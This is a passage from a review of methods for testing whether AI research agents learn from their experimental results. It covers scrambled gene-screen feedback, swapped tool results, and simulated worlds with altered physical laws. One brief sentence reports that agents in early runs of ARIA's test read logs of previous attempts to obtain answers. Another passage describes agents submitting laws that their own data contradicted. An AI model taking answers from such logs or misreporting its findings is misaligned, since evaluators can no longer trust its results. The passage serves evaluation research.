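The first term on the right is how much the results help the search. The second is the harm from following false leads, and it can be negative if a list of results, even wrong ones, helps the model recall useful genes. An evaluator needs all three conditions to measure the two terms separately.

### A search that ignored its results

In *BioDiscoveryAgent*, Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a language-model agent that chooses which genes to perturb. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it did 21% better on average across six datasets than standard Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next experiments. That advantage could come from learning during the search or from knowing the biology beforehand.

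In 2025, Gupta and colleagues ran the same agent without its external tools and scrambled both the measured values and the hit labels in its feedback. Each run had five rounds of 128 genes, chosen from more than 18,000. The figures below are averages over five runs. In the IL2 dataset, for example, hits are genes that affect the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal.

| Dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true feedback | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scrambled | Linear UCB | Random choice |
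|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 110 | 23.8 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 98 | 26 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42 | 51 | 35 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 75 | 32.2 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 87 | 34.6 |

Across the five datasets, Claude averaged 53.1 hits with true feedback and 54.1 with scrambled feedback. Two small open models also did no better with true feedback. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 36.5 hits with true feedback and 39.1 with scrambled feedback, while Qwen-2-7B averaged 27.8 and 30.0, respectively.

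Linear UCB, a classical method, fits a linear model to the results and picks genes with either a high predicted effect or a very uncertain one. It beat Claude on all five datasets, although it had no training on biology texts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because linear UCB had a numerical profile of each gene, built from earlier experiments on cancer cells, which Claude lacked. But it could use those profiles only by learning from the results, so the results clearly contained useful information. When Gupta and colleagues took the gene profiles from the small language models instead, at least one of two classical methods still beat the agent in nine of ten comparisons. The other classical method, a Gaussian process, was erratic. With the cancer-cell profiles, it found 139 hits on IL2 but fewer hits than random choice on the other four datasets.

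IL2 and IFNG are the most informative rows. On these, Claude found two to three times as many hits as random choice even with false feedback, so its advantage came from its prior knowledge. On Sanchez, it did no better than random choice even with true feedback, so scrambling the feedback could do little to lower its performance. The experiment had no condition without feedback. Gupta and colleagues concluded that language models with standard training fail at this kind of experimental design. That is a broad claim to base on three models, all from 2024 or earlier.

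### A gain that scrambling removed

*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) reports the opposite result with newer models. It uses data from Cell Painting, a method that stains cells and measures thousands of features in their images. The agent had to find genes whose removal changes one such feature, for example the brightness of a certain stain in the nucleus. It chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds, from a library of about 8,000. The study had 800 runs, covering ten target features and eight conditions with ten repeats of each combination.

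| Method | Mean hits per run |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Gaussian process | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no feedback | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, scrambled feedback | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true feedback | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true feedback and belief register | 31.4 |

With true feedback, the agent found 8.9 more hits than with no feedback and 10.9 more than with scrambled feedback. The 2.0 hits lost to false leads, the difference between scrambled feedback and none, were not statistically significant. The headline figure of 53.4% more discoveries per feature compares the agent without feedback to the last agent in the table, which also kept a written register of its hypotheses and saw which other image features each gene had changed. The scrambled control matches the simpler agent, which had neither addition, so the cleanest estimate of the gain from feedback is 44%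 (29.3 hits against 20.4).

False feedback clearly hurt the agent's performance on four of the ten features, including the three where hits were rarest. On these four, the agent found 26% to 41% fewer hits than with no feedback, which is hard to explain unless it was acting on the labels. One of the four differences was not significant at the 5% level in a separate test. Wainrib and colleagues report that the agent pursued unproductive gene families because of false hits.

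True hits led the agent to productive gene families in the same way. In one run, it tested KLK4, a gene for a protein-cutting enzyme, in round six for variety, and KLK4 was a hit. In round eight, the agent tested ten relatives of KLK4 and three were hits, compared with fewer than 2% of the genes in the library. Agents without feedback couldn't follow up on hits like this. In each round, they listed the same few categories of gene and worked further down the list.

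With the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, feedback raised the average only from 20.1 to 21.8, which was not significant. But this may be weak evidence about learning, because Sonnet 4.5 often ignored the list of available genes when given feedback. 45% of the genes it proposed were not in the library, and the software replaced them with random genes. That share rose from zero in the first round to about 60% by the sixth, so the model had less control over its experiments as results accumulated. For Sonnet 4.6, the overall share was 9%. Wainrib and colleagues scrambled feedback only for Sonnet 4.6, so Sonnet 4.5's results with feedback can only be compared with its results without it.

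### Leaving the results out

*Biology-in-the-loop* used omission to test five models on 20 gene screens, also with ten rounds of 100 genes. The prompt listed the genes already tested, with or without their hit labels. The study scored each search by its enrichment factor, roughly the number of hits found divided by the number expected from random choice. Every model did worse without labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 4.71 to 4.38, Claude Opus 4.8 from 3.86 to 3.55, and Qwen3.6-27B from 2.65 to 2.32. Across the five models, including the labels raised scores by 8% to 14%.

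These models do use their results, but most of their success comes from what they knew at the start. They could have learned more from the results. The same study trained a small specialised network, AssayFormer, on 1,349 earlier screens to choose the next batch based on previous hits and misses. On its own it scored 4.83, about level with the best language model. The score rose to 5.67 when Gemini, which had the better prior, chose the first three batches and AssayFormer, which made better use of the results, chose the remaining seven.

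In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) replayed 36 published experiments that had measured the effects of single mutations on a protein. A small statistical model predicted which mutations work best, and it was retrained on all the measurements after each round. A language model, Claude Opus 5, read a report on the predictor's errors and proposed changes to its settings, including the rule for picking the next 96 mutations to measure, but did not choose mutations itself. The software kept a change to the predictor only if it improved accuracy on data already collected.

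Over six rounds, Opus 5 was no better than random changes at the main task, ranking unseen mutations (difference in transformed rank correlation −0.008, 95% interval −0.034 to +0.018). It recovered more of the best mutations than random changes did, but an agent that made one recommendation in the first round and then stopped recovered about as many (0.390 against 0.391 on a scale from 0 to 1). Reducing the detailed report to a single score made almost no difference to the ranking.

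A later search found settings that would have raised the ranking score by 0.072, so a shortage of better settings does not explain this result. Zeng and Luo say they have not shown that repeated feedback is worthless, and their interval allows for a small effect. In an exploratory arm where the experimenters fixed the rule for choosing measurements, the language model's changes to the predictor helped. But they did not run a single-recommendation version of that arm, so the benefit may have come entirely from a good first guess.

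### Why the studies disagree

Zeng and Luo's null result is the easiest to reconcile with the others. Their predictor learned from every new measurement whatever the language model did, so the language model had less to add. It is harder to explain why Gupta and colleagues found no effect of scrambling while Wainrib and colleagues found a large one. Wainrib and colleagues suggest that better models, data with more structure to exploit, and more repeats explain the difference.

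The number of repeats can't be the main reason. A 44% gain would have added about 25 hits to Claude's score on IL2, which should be visible even in five runs.

The data are also a doubtful explanation. Linear UCB's success shows that Gupta and colleagues' datasets had learnable structure, though it may be harder to see from gene names than in the Cell Painting data. Five of the 20 screens in *Biology-in-the-loop* also come from the publications behind the IL2 and Carnevale datasets. The study doesn't report the effect of omission for each screen, but the overlap makes it less likely that this kind of data is unsuitable.

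The best-supported reason for the change is that the models improved. Feedback helped Sonnet 4.6 but had no detectable benefit for Sonnet 4.5, and all five of the newer models in *Biology-in-the-loop* did better with it. Sticking to the gene list probably doesn't explain the whole change, because Gupta and colleagues' datasets covered almost the whole genome, so a gene that the model recalled from memory would usually have been available. General ability also doesn't determine how much a model benefits, since Qwen3.6-27B was the weakest of the five but gained the largest percentage from feedback.

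Two other differences have received too little attention. One is the number of rounds. An agent chooses its first batch without results, so feedback could influence four batches in Gupta and colleagues' runs and nine in Wainrib and colleagues'. Wainrib and colleagues describe one run with feedback and one without in enough detail to count hits by round. The agent with feedback had 18 hits after five rounds and 35 after ten, while the agent without it had 17 and 28. The agent with feedback was luckier in the first round, before it had any results, and found fewer hits than the other from round two to round five (10 against 12). This is a single pair of runs, but the average gap across all runs also widened as results accumulated, so a five-round test might have missed much of the effect.

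The other difference is the prompt. Wainrib and colleagues' software gave the agent the five most common prefixes among the names of successful genes, with an instruction to look for genes with similar names. Related genes often share a prefix, so the software had already done part of the inference. The agent with the belief register got a similar summary of the image features that hits had in common, so no condition shows what Sonnet 4.6 does with raw results alone. The prompt in *Biology-in-the-loop* had no such summary and included the instruction to "use only your knowledge of biology", which might even discourage the model from learning from the results. This could partly explain why feedback was worth 44% in one study and 8% to 14% in the other.

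The strength of the prior also matters, because an agent that starts with better guesses has less to gain from results. Without feedback, Sonnet 4.6 found about 1.9 times as many hits as random choice on the image features, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.4 times as many on screens whose descriptions named the drug, the cell type and the purpose of the experiment. The researchers had selected those screens partly because a language model could predict some hits from the description.

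No study has varied these factors one at a time. The most likely explanation is that the 2024 models benefited little from feedback over five rounds, and that newer models use it to a degree that depends on the prompt and their prior knowledge. Running a current model in Gupta and colleagues' setup, for five and for ten rounds, would be an inexpensive way to test most of this explanation. Until then, an evaluator should assume that the result of a scrambling test applies only to the model, scaffold and kind of task tested.

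### Replacing a single result

Scrambling every result in a run changes the agent's choices as well as its evidence. The agent reacts to the first false result, and its history soon differs from that of the run on true feedback. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, show how large this reaction can be. They studied models that answer questions about detailed images using a tool that crops and enlarges parts of them. When they replaced every crop with one from a random place in the same image, the accuracy of one model, Mini-o3, fell from 88% to 24% on one benchmark. But Mini-o3 often identified the crop as wrong and requested another, and 85% of its runs hit the limit on tool calls. Forcing it to answer at that point recovered some, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

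To isolate the effect of one result, Wang and colleagues held the run fixed up to a single tool call. They kept everything the model had written, including the request for a particular crop, and continued from there in two ways, once with the real crop and once with a crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the image. In both cases they then added the marker that opens the model's final answer and read off the probability of each answer option. From these they calculated a gap:

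*g* = P(correct option) − P(strongest wrong option)

Visual Evidence Gain is the rise in this gap after the real crop minus the rise after the false one. The gap before the call cancels, so

VEG = (*g*_real − *g*_before) − (*g*_false − *g*_before) = *g*_real − *g*_false

For example, suppose the gap is 0.20 before the call, 0.70 after the real crop and 0.35 after the false one. The real crop raised the gap by 0.50, but any crop would have raised it by 0.15, so the evidence itself contributed 0.35.

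| Model | Rise after real crop | Rise after false crop | Visual Evidence Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

DeepEyes is the most striking case. It became much surer of the right answer after using the tool, but 87% of the increase also occurred with an irrelevant crop, and its benchmark accuracy stayed at 83% to 84% when all of its crops were replaced. A person reading its trace would see it look closer and then answer correctly, and would assume that the crop had helped. Qwen3-VL-8B, in contrast, gained almost nothing from a false crop. In the runs it got wrong, its average Visual Evidence Gain was −0.20, meaning that the real crops had pushed it away from the right answer.

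A value near zero may mean that the model ignored the result, or that it was already so nearly certain that no crop could add much. Wang and colleagues describe a call as saturated when the gap before it is above 0.95. Saturated calls made up 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls and had an average gain of about zero, compared with 0.55 for the rest. A research agent may be in the same position when it reads a fifth repeat of an experiment after four that agreed. An evaluator should therefore record how confident the agent was before the call, and preferably replace a result that the agent needed.

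The method carries over to research agents with small changes. In the classifier example from the first section, the evaluator would stop the run when the agent opens the file of accuracies, swap the "with" and "without" labels in what the agent sees, and let it continue. Closed models usually don't reveal the probabilities that Wang and colleagues used, but if the evaluator can restore the run from the saved point, it can continue the original and swapped versions many times each and count how often the conclusion changes. The false result must also agree with the rest of the history. If the agent has already printed the average difference of +0.6, swapping the labels in a later table creates a contradiction, and an agent that keeps its conclusion may be trusting the earlier figure.

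### From the search to the conclusion

The gene-screen studies count hits and the protein study scores a predictor, so none of them checks what conclusion the agent would write. An agent can choose its experiments well and still base its conclusion on its prior. In the classifier example, it might notice that the technique helps only at high learning rates, spend its remaining runs there, and then still report the "yes, modestly" that its prior suggested. Scrambling the accuracies would make its choice of runs worse without changing that conclusion.

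Conversely, an agent's conclusions can depend on its results even when its choice of experiments does not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose genes in much the same way regardless of the feedback, but the laboratory values for those genes were real. If it had ended by listing the tested genes with the largest effects, the list would have depended entirely on the data. A search driven by the agent's prior beliefs wastes experiments, but it does not necessarily lead to a false report.

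The belief register in Wainrib and colleagues' study is the closest any of the four studies comes to a written conclusion, and it shows how the agent interpreted its results, which a count of hits does not. In one entry, the agent noted that three genes of the immunoproteasome, a variant of the machinery that breaks down proteins in cells, had been misses, "confirming specificity to constitutive proteasome", the ordinary form. But around 98% of all genes in these experiments were misses, so three more were to be expected whether or not the hypothesis was true. The agent had used its results to pick the next batch, but its interpretation still went well beyond them. Wainrib and colleagues did not run the register with scrambled feedback, so it is unknown whether the agent would have claimed confirmation from scrambled results too.

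An evaluator can test the conclusion separately by letting the search finish on true feedback, then replacing the last table of results that the agent reads before writing its report. The evaluator also has to replace any earlier copies of those results. Both versions then have the same experiments, so a difference between their reports beyond ordinary run-to-run variation must come from how the agent used the results when writing. This also takes much less compute than scrambling a whole search, because the agent repeats only the final step.

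## Experiments in simulated worlds where the familiar answer is wrong

An agent given an edited data file may decide that the file is faulty, as Sonnet did when it found a rod gene active in cones. It has less reason to doubt results from a simulated world, because the evaluator writes the law that produces them, and every measurement is correct for that world apart from any noise the evaluator adds. If that law differs from the textbook law, an agent that answers from memory will be wrong.

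The usual design pairs a textbook world with an altered one, such as Chauhan's inverse-square gravity and its variant with an exponent of 2.3. The task wording, measured quantities and data format stay the same. The difference in scores shows how much an agent relied on memory, provided the altered law is no harder to find from the data. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses a looser version, with an ordinary room containing three balls as the control for 14 scenes that each change one physical law.

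Evaluators also differ in how much they warn the agent. *SciGame* tells the agent that the world may differ from familiar laws. Chauhan gives the variables neutral names (a mild form of the name-hiding described earlier) and never labels a world as familiar or altered. An agent would get no such warning in ordinary research, so one that passes after being warned can follow data that contradict a familiar law, but might not do so unprompted.

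### What SciGame compares

*SciGame* covers 20 classic relations, such as Coulomb's law and the period of a pendulum, and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, which the models should not have seen in training. Each relation has an original world and an altered one. In one altered world, the force between two charges is inversely proportional to distance instead of distance squared. In another, a pendulum's period depends on the mass of the bob.

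The agent submits a formula for each measured quantity, along with an explanation. In the easier task, called identification, it receives a formula that contains both laws:

G(x; s) = (1 − s) g(x) + s g′(x)

Here g is the original law, g′ is the altered one, and s is a hidden switch that the simulator always sets to 0 or 1. The agent only has to work out which. In the harder task, discovery, it gets no candidate formula. Both tasks run under three conditions:

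- Prior-only: the agent sees no data.
- Fixed: it sees four observations that the evaluators chose in advance.
- Adaptive: it runs its own experiments, with no preset limit, until its confidence in one hypothesis passes a threshold. Before each experiment it must forecast the result under at least two hypotheses.

A run passes the weak standard if it follows the protocol and all its predictions on hidden inputs fall within a set tolerance. The strict standard also requires the formula to match the true one exactly. The results below are for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, with the weak pass rate before the slash and the strict pass rate after it.

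| Task for GPT-6 Astra | Prior-only | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification, classic law, original | 98% / 78% | 100% / 82% | 100% / 80% |
| Identification, classic law, altered | 0% / 0% | 100% / 88% | 100% / 85% |
| Identification, recent law, original | 25% / 8% | 78% / 39% | 97% / 49% |
| Identification, recent law, altered | 8% / 0% | 72% / 38% | 96% / 44% |
| Discovery, classic law, original | 57% / 37% | 100% / 67% | 100% / 63% |
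| Discovery, classic law, altered | 0% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 95% / 2% |
| Discovery, recent law, original | 24% / 0% | 90% / 21% | 100% / 19% |
| Discovery, recent law, altered | 0% / 0% | 42% / 10% | 99% / 17% |

Comparing the prior-only condition with either of the others isolates the effect of the data. For the altered classic laws, Astra went from 0% to 95% on the weak standard once it could experiment. Memory can't explain the increase, because *SciGame* scored each world's true equations in the other world and all of them failed. This is some of the clearest evidence so far that an agent's conclusion depended on its own experiments.

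The strict results look much worse. With its own experiments, Astra recovered the exact formula for 63% of original classic laws and 2% of altered ones. It had instead found formulas that predict well but lack the true form, and *SciGame* notes that strong models tend to fit polynomials. *SciGame* also suggests that familiar priors may keep models from accepting the altered relations, but this doesn't fit Astra's results, since a model that kept using Coulomb's law would also have failed the weak standard.

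The altered classic laws are also more complicated. The list of alterations has three changes for nearly every law, typically a new exponent, a further power transformation and a term that makes two inputs interact. These changes evidently apply together, since each law has only one altered world. Even an agent with no knowledge of physics would find such a formula harder to recover than Coulomb's law, but the study did not test such an agent for comparison. In identification, where the prompt contained both formulas, Astra still met the strict standard in only 80% to 88% of runs on classic laws when it had data, so part of the strict failure rate must come from how the model writes a law down.

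Identification is a better test for an effect of the prior, because the agent does not have to come up with the altered law itself. With four observations, the four strongest models passed the weak standard in at least 95% of runs on altered classic laws. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 95% on the originals to 45% on the altered versions, Qwen3.7 Plus from 87% to 40%, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash from 97% to 58%. These three models often answered wrongly even though the prompt contained the right formula and the data favoured it. Some of these failures may be errors in handling a longer formula. Setting *s* to 0 always gives the familiar law, so a model that guessed 0 whenever it could not do the arithmetic would also produce this pattern.

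### Whether choosing the experiments helps

The next table gives each model's weak pass rate on the discovery task for classic laws. Without data, no model passed in any altered world.

| Model | Original, prior-only | Original, fixed | Original, adaptive | Altered, fixed | Altered, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 100% | 98% | 18% | 85% |
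| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 100% | 100% | 18% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 100% | 75% | 15% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 92% | 75% | 15% | 28% |
| K2-Horizon | 42% | 73% | 57% | 10% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 52% | 87% | 48% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 52% | 78% | 37% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 20% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With four observations, most models could complete a law they already knew, but none could reliably work out an unfamiliar one. In altered worlds, the strongest models did far better when they could experiment, but weaker models often did worse.

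The adaptive condition lets models run more experiments as well as choose them, so better results there do not by themselves show that strong models choose good experiments. On the recent laws, successful discovery runs in altered worlds mostly took between 9 and 64 experiments. When *SciGame* compared the two conditions at eight observations, the preset condition had the higher success rate. Astra passed 65% of altered recent laws with eight preset observations, but had solved only 31% by its eighth experiment when it chose its own. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the adaptive agent, which did not know it would be assessed after eight experiments. Still, the large gain in the adaptive condition seems to come at least as much from having more data as from choosing which data to collect.

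The weaker models' losses are also hard to interpret. Qwen3.6 Plus passed 20% of original classic laws with no data and none when it could experiment. More data should not make a model worse at recalling Coulomb's law. The adaptive condition requires a structured report at every step and fails any run that breaks the stopping rule, so the model may have had trouble following the protocol.

An agent's written explanations are a poor guide to how accurate its predictions are. When GPT-5.6 Terra ran its own experiments on altered recent laws, it averaged 0.82 out of 1 for its explanations but 0.06 out of 1 for its predictions.

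### Altered worlds without a familiar twin

Some benchmarks use only altered worlds. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes 12 textbook laws step by step into 108 new ones and places each in three settings (alone, inside a simple system and inside a complex one). GPT-5, the best of 11 models, recovered the correct form of the law in 76% of the 324 tasks, while GPT-4.1 did so in 6%.

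Without textbook worlds for comparison, we can't tell from these scores how much knowing the familiar law hurts an agent's performance. But the same laws appear in all three settings, so we can compare results across settings. GPT-5 recovered 88% of the most heavily altered laws when they stood alone and 40% inside complex systems. The laws were just as unfamiliar in both cases, so most of the drop must come from the difficulty of isolating a law from its surroundings. Small amounts of measurement noise also lowered accuracy sharply. A code interpreter helped weaker models but could hurt stronger ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute this harm to models switching too early from exploring to fitting and settling for a formula that was good enough.

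*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a similar test by ARIA, a British research funding agency. ARIA's system, Albert, divides the work among language-model agents that propose hypotheses, choose an experiment and run it with simulated instruments. ARIA placed Albert in five virtual worlds, each with about five rules unlike anything on Earth. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the world of causal relationships. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found only two of the chemistry rules but all of the causal ones. With either model, it found no more than three rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds.

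These figures come from lenient scoring. ARIA counted the best of three runs in each world and did not penalise wrong rules, so an agent could list textbook rules alongside the true ones without lowering its score. ARIA also found that, in early runs, agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts when they could reach them. Like an answer recalled from training, an answer taken from an old log does not come from the agent's own experiments, but altering the world does not stop the agent from using it. ARIA now isolates the runs from one another.

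### Twenty-two trials in Synthetic Universes

Chauhan's benchmark, Synthetic Universes, tests whether an agent can fit the data without finding the correct law. The agent, a fresh instance of Claude Code, receives a table of observations and does not choose experiments. It can run any analysis before reporting a law. A program then runs that law forward and compares the result with a continuation of the same motion and with a new motion from a different start. A separate test checks whether the law has the right form.

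The plan was for 60 trials, covering six kinds of world, each in a familiar and an altered version, with five random seeds per version. At the time of writing, Chauhan had graded 22 trials, 20 of them in altered worlds.

| Altered world | Change to the law | Predicts well | Right law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Force grows as displacement to the power 1.3, not 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gravity | Force falls as distance to the power 2.3, not 2 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
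| Drag | Drag grows as speed to the power 1.6, not 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pendulum | Extra term that grows with the angle | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Conservation | Under review | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Coupling | Under review | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

In familiar worlds the agent succeeded on both counts in two of two trials, while in altered worlds it found 5 correct laws out of 20. Two familiar trials are too few to show that the prior has a large effect. The 95% interval runs from 34% to 100% for the familiar worlds and from 11% to 47% for the altered ones. The familiar trials also cover only springs and gravity. Chauhan does not claim to have measured an effect of the prior, and notes that no other model and no method without training in physics has yet attempted the same tasks.

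In the conservation worlds, different runs repeatedly found a conserved quantity that the designer had not intended, and it held to within numerical noise. These agents got no credit for recovering their world's law, although what they had found was true. Chauhan therefore excludes these worlds from the main conclusions.

In one of the drag trials, the agent let the exponent vary and got a fitted value near 1.54, close to the true 1.6. It then reported ordinary linear drag, with an exponent of 1, because that was simpler. The linear law passed the prediction test, with errors of 0.023 on the continuation and 0.084 on the new motion, both under the limit of 0.10.

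The agent appears to have seen the evidence and chosen linear drag anyway, either because that law is familiar or because it is simpler, which is the reason the agent gave. To tell these motives apart, an evaluator would need a world in which the familiar law is the more complicated option.

### How a wrong law can predict well

A wrong law can still predict well within the range of conditions tested. Suppose drag equals speed to the power 1.6 and an object slows from speed 1 to speed 0.5. Its deceleration falls from 1.00 to 0.33. A linear law with a coefficient of 0.8 gives 0.80 and 0.40, which is too weak at the start and too strong at the end, so the errors partly cancel. Drag also brings the object towards rest under either law, which limits how far the two predictions can diverge. At speed 3, the true deceleration is 5.8 but the linear law gives 2.4, so a test with faster objects would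 have revealed the mistake.

One of the pendulum trials had a similar result. The agent reported a simple linear oscillator, which is nearly right for small swings, and its errors were below 0.01 on both tests.

The gravity trials show the reverse, with four of five agents finding an exponent near 2.3 but only one passing the prediction test. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the other constants cause prediction errors that build up over many orbits. If an agent gets the orbital period wrong by 1%, the planet's predicted position is off by a tenth of an orbit after ten orbits, and the law does badly on a test that compares positions.

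*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found both patterns with other laws. GPT-5.5's fit to the Keeling curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, scored above the reference, though the model had recovered only the trend. For the way glass bends light of different colours, it recovered the full hidden law but scored below the reference for fit. In a task on how much light a solution absorbs, all 14 models recovered the published form of the law, but none found the full hidden one. Either a strong prior or a hard-to-detect hidden part could explain this result, and the score alone can't distinguish them.

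An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent followed its evidence needs both measures, because an agent can score well on prediction with a law it recited, or score badly with one it worked out from the data.

### Checking that the data can tell the laws apart

An agent that reports the textbook law has done nothing wrong if the data fit that law and the altered law equally well. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object circling a fixed centre at distance 1 and speed 1. Circular motion at distance *r* and speed *v* needs an inward acceleration of *v*²/*r*, which here is 1. An inverse-square force supplies 1/*r*², and a spring-like force supplies *r*. Both equal 1 at this distance, so both produce the same circle with the same timing, and no amount of data from this orbit, however precise, could distinguish the two laws.

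A different experiment separates them at once. If the object starts at rest at distance 2, the inverse-square force accelerates it at 1/4 and the spring-like force at 2. After 0.4 units of time, the two laws predict distances that differ by Δ = 0.138. Suppose each reading has random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1, and the experimenter averages *n* releases and picks the law with the nearer prediction. The chance of picking the wrong one is

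P(error) = Φ(−√*n* · Δ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to 25% after one release and 0.3% after 16. For the circular orbit Δ is zero, so the chance stays at 50% for ever.

Small changes to an experiment can matter as much as the choice of experiment. To reduce the error to 1%, Yuan and Liu need 179 releases if they read the distance after 0.2 units of time, but only 3 if they wait until 0.6. If they instead release the object from a distance of about 1.03, the two laws give identical readings at 0.6, so repeating that reading is useless. An uncalibrated instrument can also hide a difference. A strong response through a weak sensor looks the same as a weak response through a strong one, and only measuring something already known can tell them apart.

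The number of releases needed also depends on which two laws are being compared. Powers of 2 and 2.3 are much closer than an inverse-square force and a spring. They give accelerations of 0.25 and 0.20 at distance 2, and by the formula above it would take about 15,000 releases, read at 0.4, to separate them with 1% error, compared with 12 for the inverse-square force and the spring. A slightly off-circular orbit can separate the two powers with far less experimentation. Its closest point to the centre stays in the same place under an inverse-square law but moves forward by about 70 degrees per orbit under a power of 2.3. One of Chauhan's agents used this movement to reject the power of 2.

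So the evaluator has to check the data that the agent actually gets. Chauhan's planned check fits both kinds of law to each table of observations. A law with a free exponent always fits at least as well as one with the exponent fixed at 2, so the comparison includes a penalty for the extra parameter:

BIC = *N* ln *E* + *k* ln *N*

Here *N* is the number of observations, *E* is the average squared error of the best fit and *k* is the number of fitted parameters. The law with the lower score is selected. With 200 observations, an extra parameter adds ln 200, or about 5.3, to the score, so the free exponent lowers the score only if it reduces the average squared error by more than about 2.6%. The selected law must then pass the prediction tests.

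Chauhan had not finished this check, so it is unclear why agents failed in the altered worlds. In the spring trials, where no agent succeeded on either measure, the swings may have been too small to reveal the altered force. A planned set of 40 runs would keep the law fixed while widening the range of swings for the spring and lengthening the observed stretch of orbit for gravity. If agents recover the law more often as the data become more decisive, evidence can overcome the familiar answer. If they still fail when the data clearly favour the altered law, it becomes more likely that they stick to the familiar answer despite the evidence.

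The same question applies to *SciGame*. Its check shows that neither world's equations work in the other, which is enough for identification, where the agent chooses between two known laws. In discovery, the agent must find the altered law among all possible formulas. Four observations can be enough to rule out Coulomb's law but far too few to determine an exponent, a power transformation and an interaction term. The 20% pass rate in discovery is therefore weak evidence about whether models resist unfamiliar laws.

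### Three ways to submit the wrong law

Even when the data could have settled the question, an agent may hold to its prior, explore too narrowly, or submit a law that its own data contradict. These failures call for different remedies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, replayed 31 archived runs by three frontier-model agents and found clear examples of narrow exploration and of submitted laws that the agent's own data contradicted.

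The runs came from the benchmark in *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which has 22 simulated worlds with strange physics, such as hidden particles or forces that change over time. The agent places test particles, watches them move and submits a law with an explanation. The best of 11 models passed about half the worlds.

In one replayed run, the agent submitted a law that missed its own observations by 3.7 times the measurement noise. Nothing in its data supported that law over the alternatives it had not tried, and a simple comparison with the log would have exposed the problem. In another run, the agent experimented only under mild conditions, where a wrong force law and the right one predict the same motion. Its law fit all its observations and even matched the benchmark's hidden test motions to within noise, but the force was wrong. As in the circular orbit example,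 the data could not distinguish the two laws, but here the agent could have run a better experiment and didn't. He et al. don't report how many of the 31 runs followed each pattern.

An evaluator with the log and the true law can sort most failures by asking how the submitted law fits the agent's own data.

| Failure | Fit to the agent's own data | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Submits a contradicted law | Misses by much more than the noise | See whether the agent had a better law and dropped it |
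| Explores too narrowly | Fits, but so does the true law | Find a permitted experiment that separates the two |
| Holds to the prior | Data favour another law, yet the agent reports the familiar one | Repeat with an equally simple law that is not familiar |

The categories overlap. A strong prior can cause narrow exploration, because an agent that is sure of the inverse-square law may see no reason to test unusual distances. An agent may also submit a law that its data contradict simply because it ran out of ideas. To attribute the error to the prior, the evaluator has to show that the agent treats the familiar law more leniently than an unfamiliar one with the same support.

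Narrow exploration is easier to test for. Wiemann and colleagues replace the agent's chosen starting positions with random ones but still have it analyse the results. If the agent does as well with random experiments, its own choices added nothing, which was largely the case for the open-source models.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common these failures are by sorting the failed runs of a simple agent that used Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. On *NewtonBench*, the most common failure was making claims that the agent's own data did not support, and on a benchmark of enzyme chemistry it was narrow exploration. In about a quarter of failures on each benchmark, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. Some of these failures may not involve a prior from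 training, since the hypothesis may have been a guess the agent made earlier in the run. The proportions come from one small model, and they changed with the task.

He and colleagues also tried a remedy. After each experiment, their software showed the agent how poorly its current law fit the data collected so far and what range of conditions its experiments had covered. The agent had to respond to both in a sentence before it could continue. When the same information was at the top of the prompt instead, the agent never mentioned it during an entire run.

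He and colleagues compared two runs in a world with three hidden kinds of particle. Without the readings, the agent tried twelve laws, and its fitting error stayed above twenty times the noise level. It submitted one anyway, and the judge gave its explanation 0.4 out of 1. With the readings, the agent got stuck at the same point, but in the fourth round it noted that the misfit was far above the noise and decided to test whether the particles differed in kind. Its error fell to about twice the noise level, and its explanation scored 1.0. The researchers call this single pair of runs an existence proof. It shows that an agent can sometimes abandon a failing law when something makes it look at the misfit.

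## Planted effects and datasets with no effect

When the question is only whether something makes a difference, an agent that relies on its prior will tend to answer yes, in line with most published papers. An evaluator can test for this by giving the agent null datasets, in which nothing makes a difference, alongside datasets with a planted effect of known size.

### How far the literature overstates success

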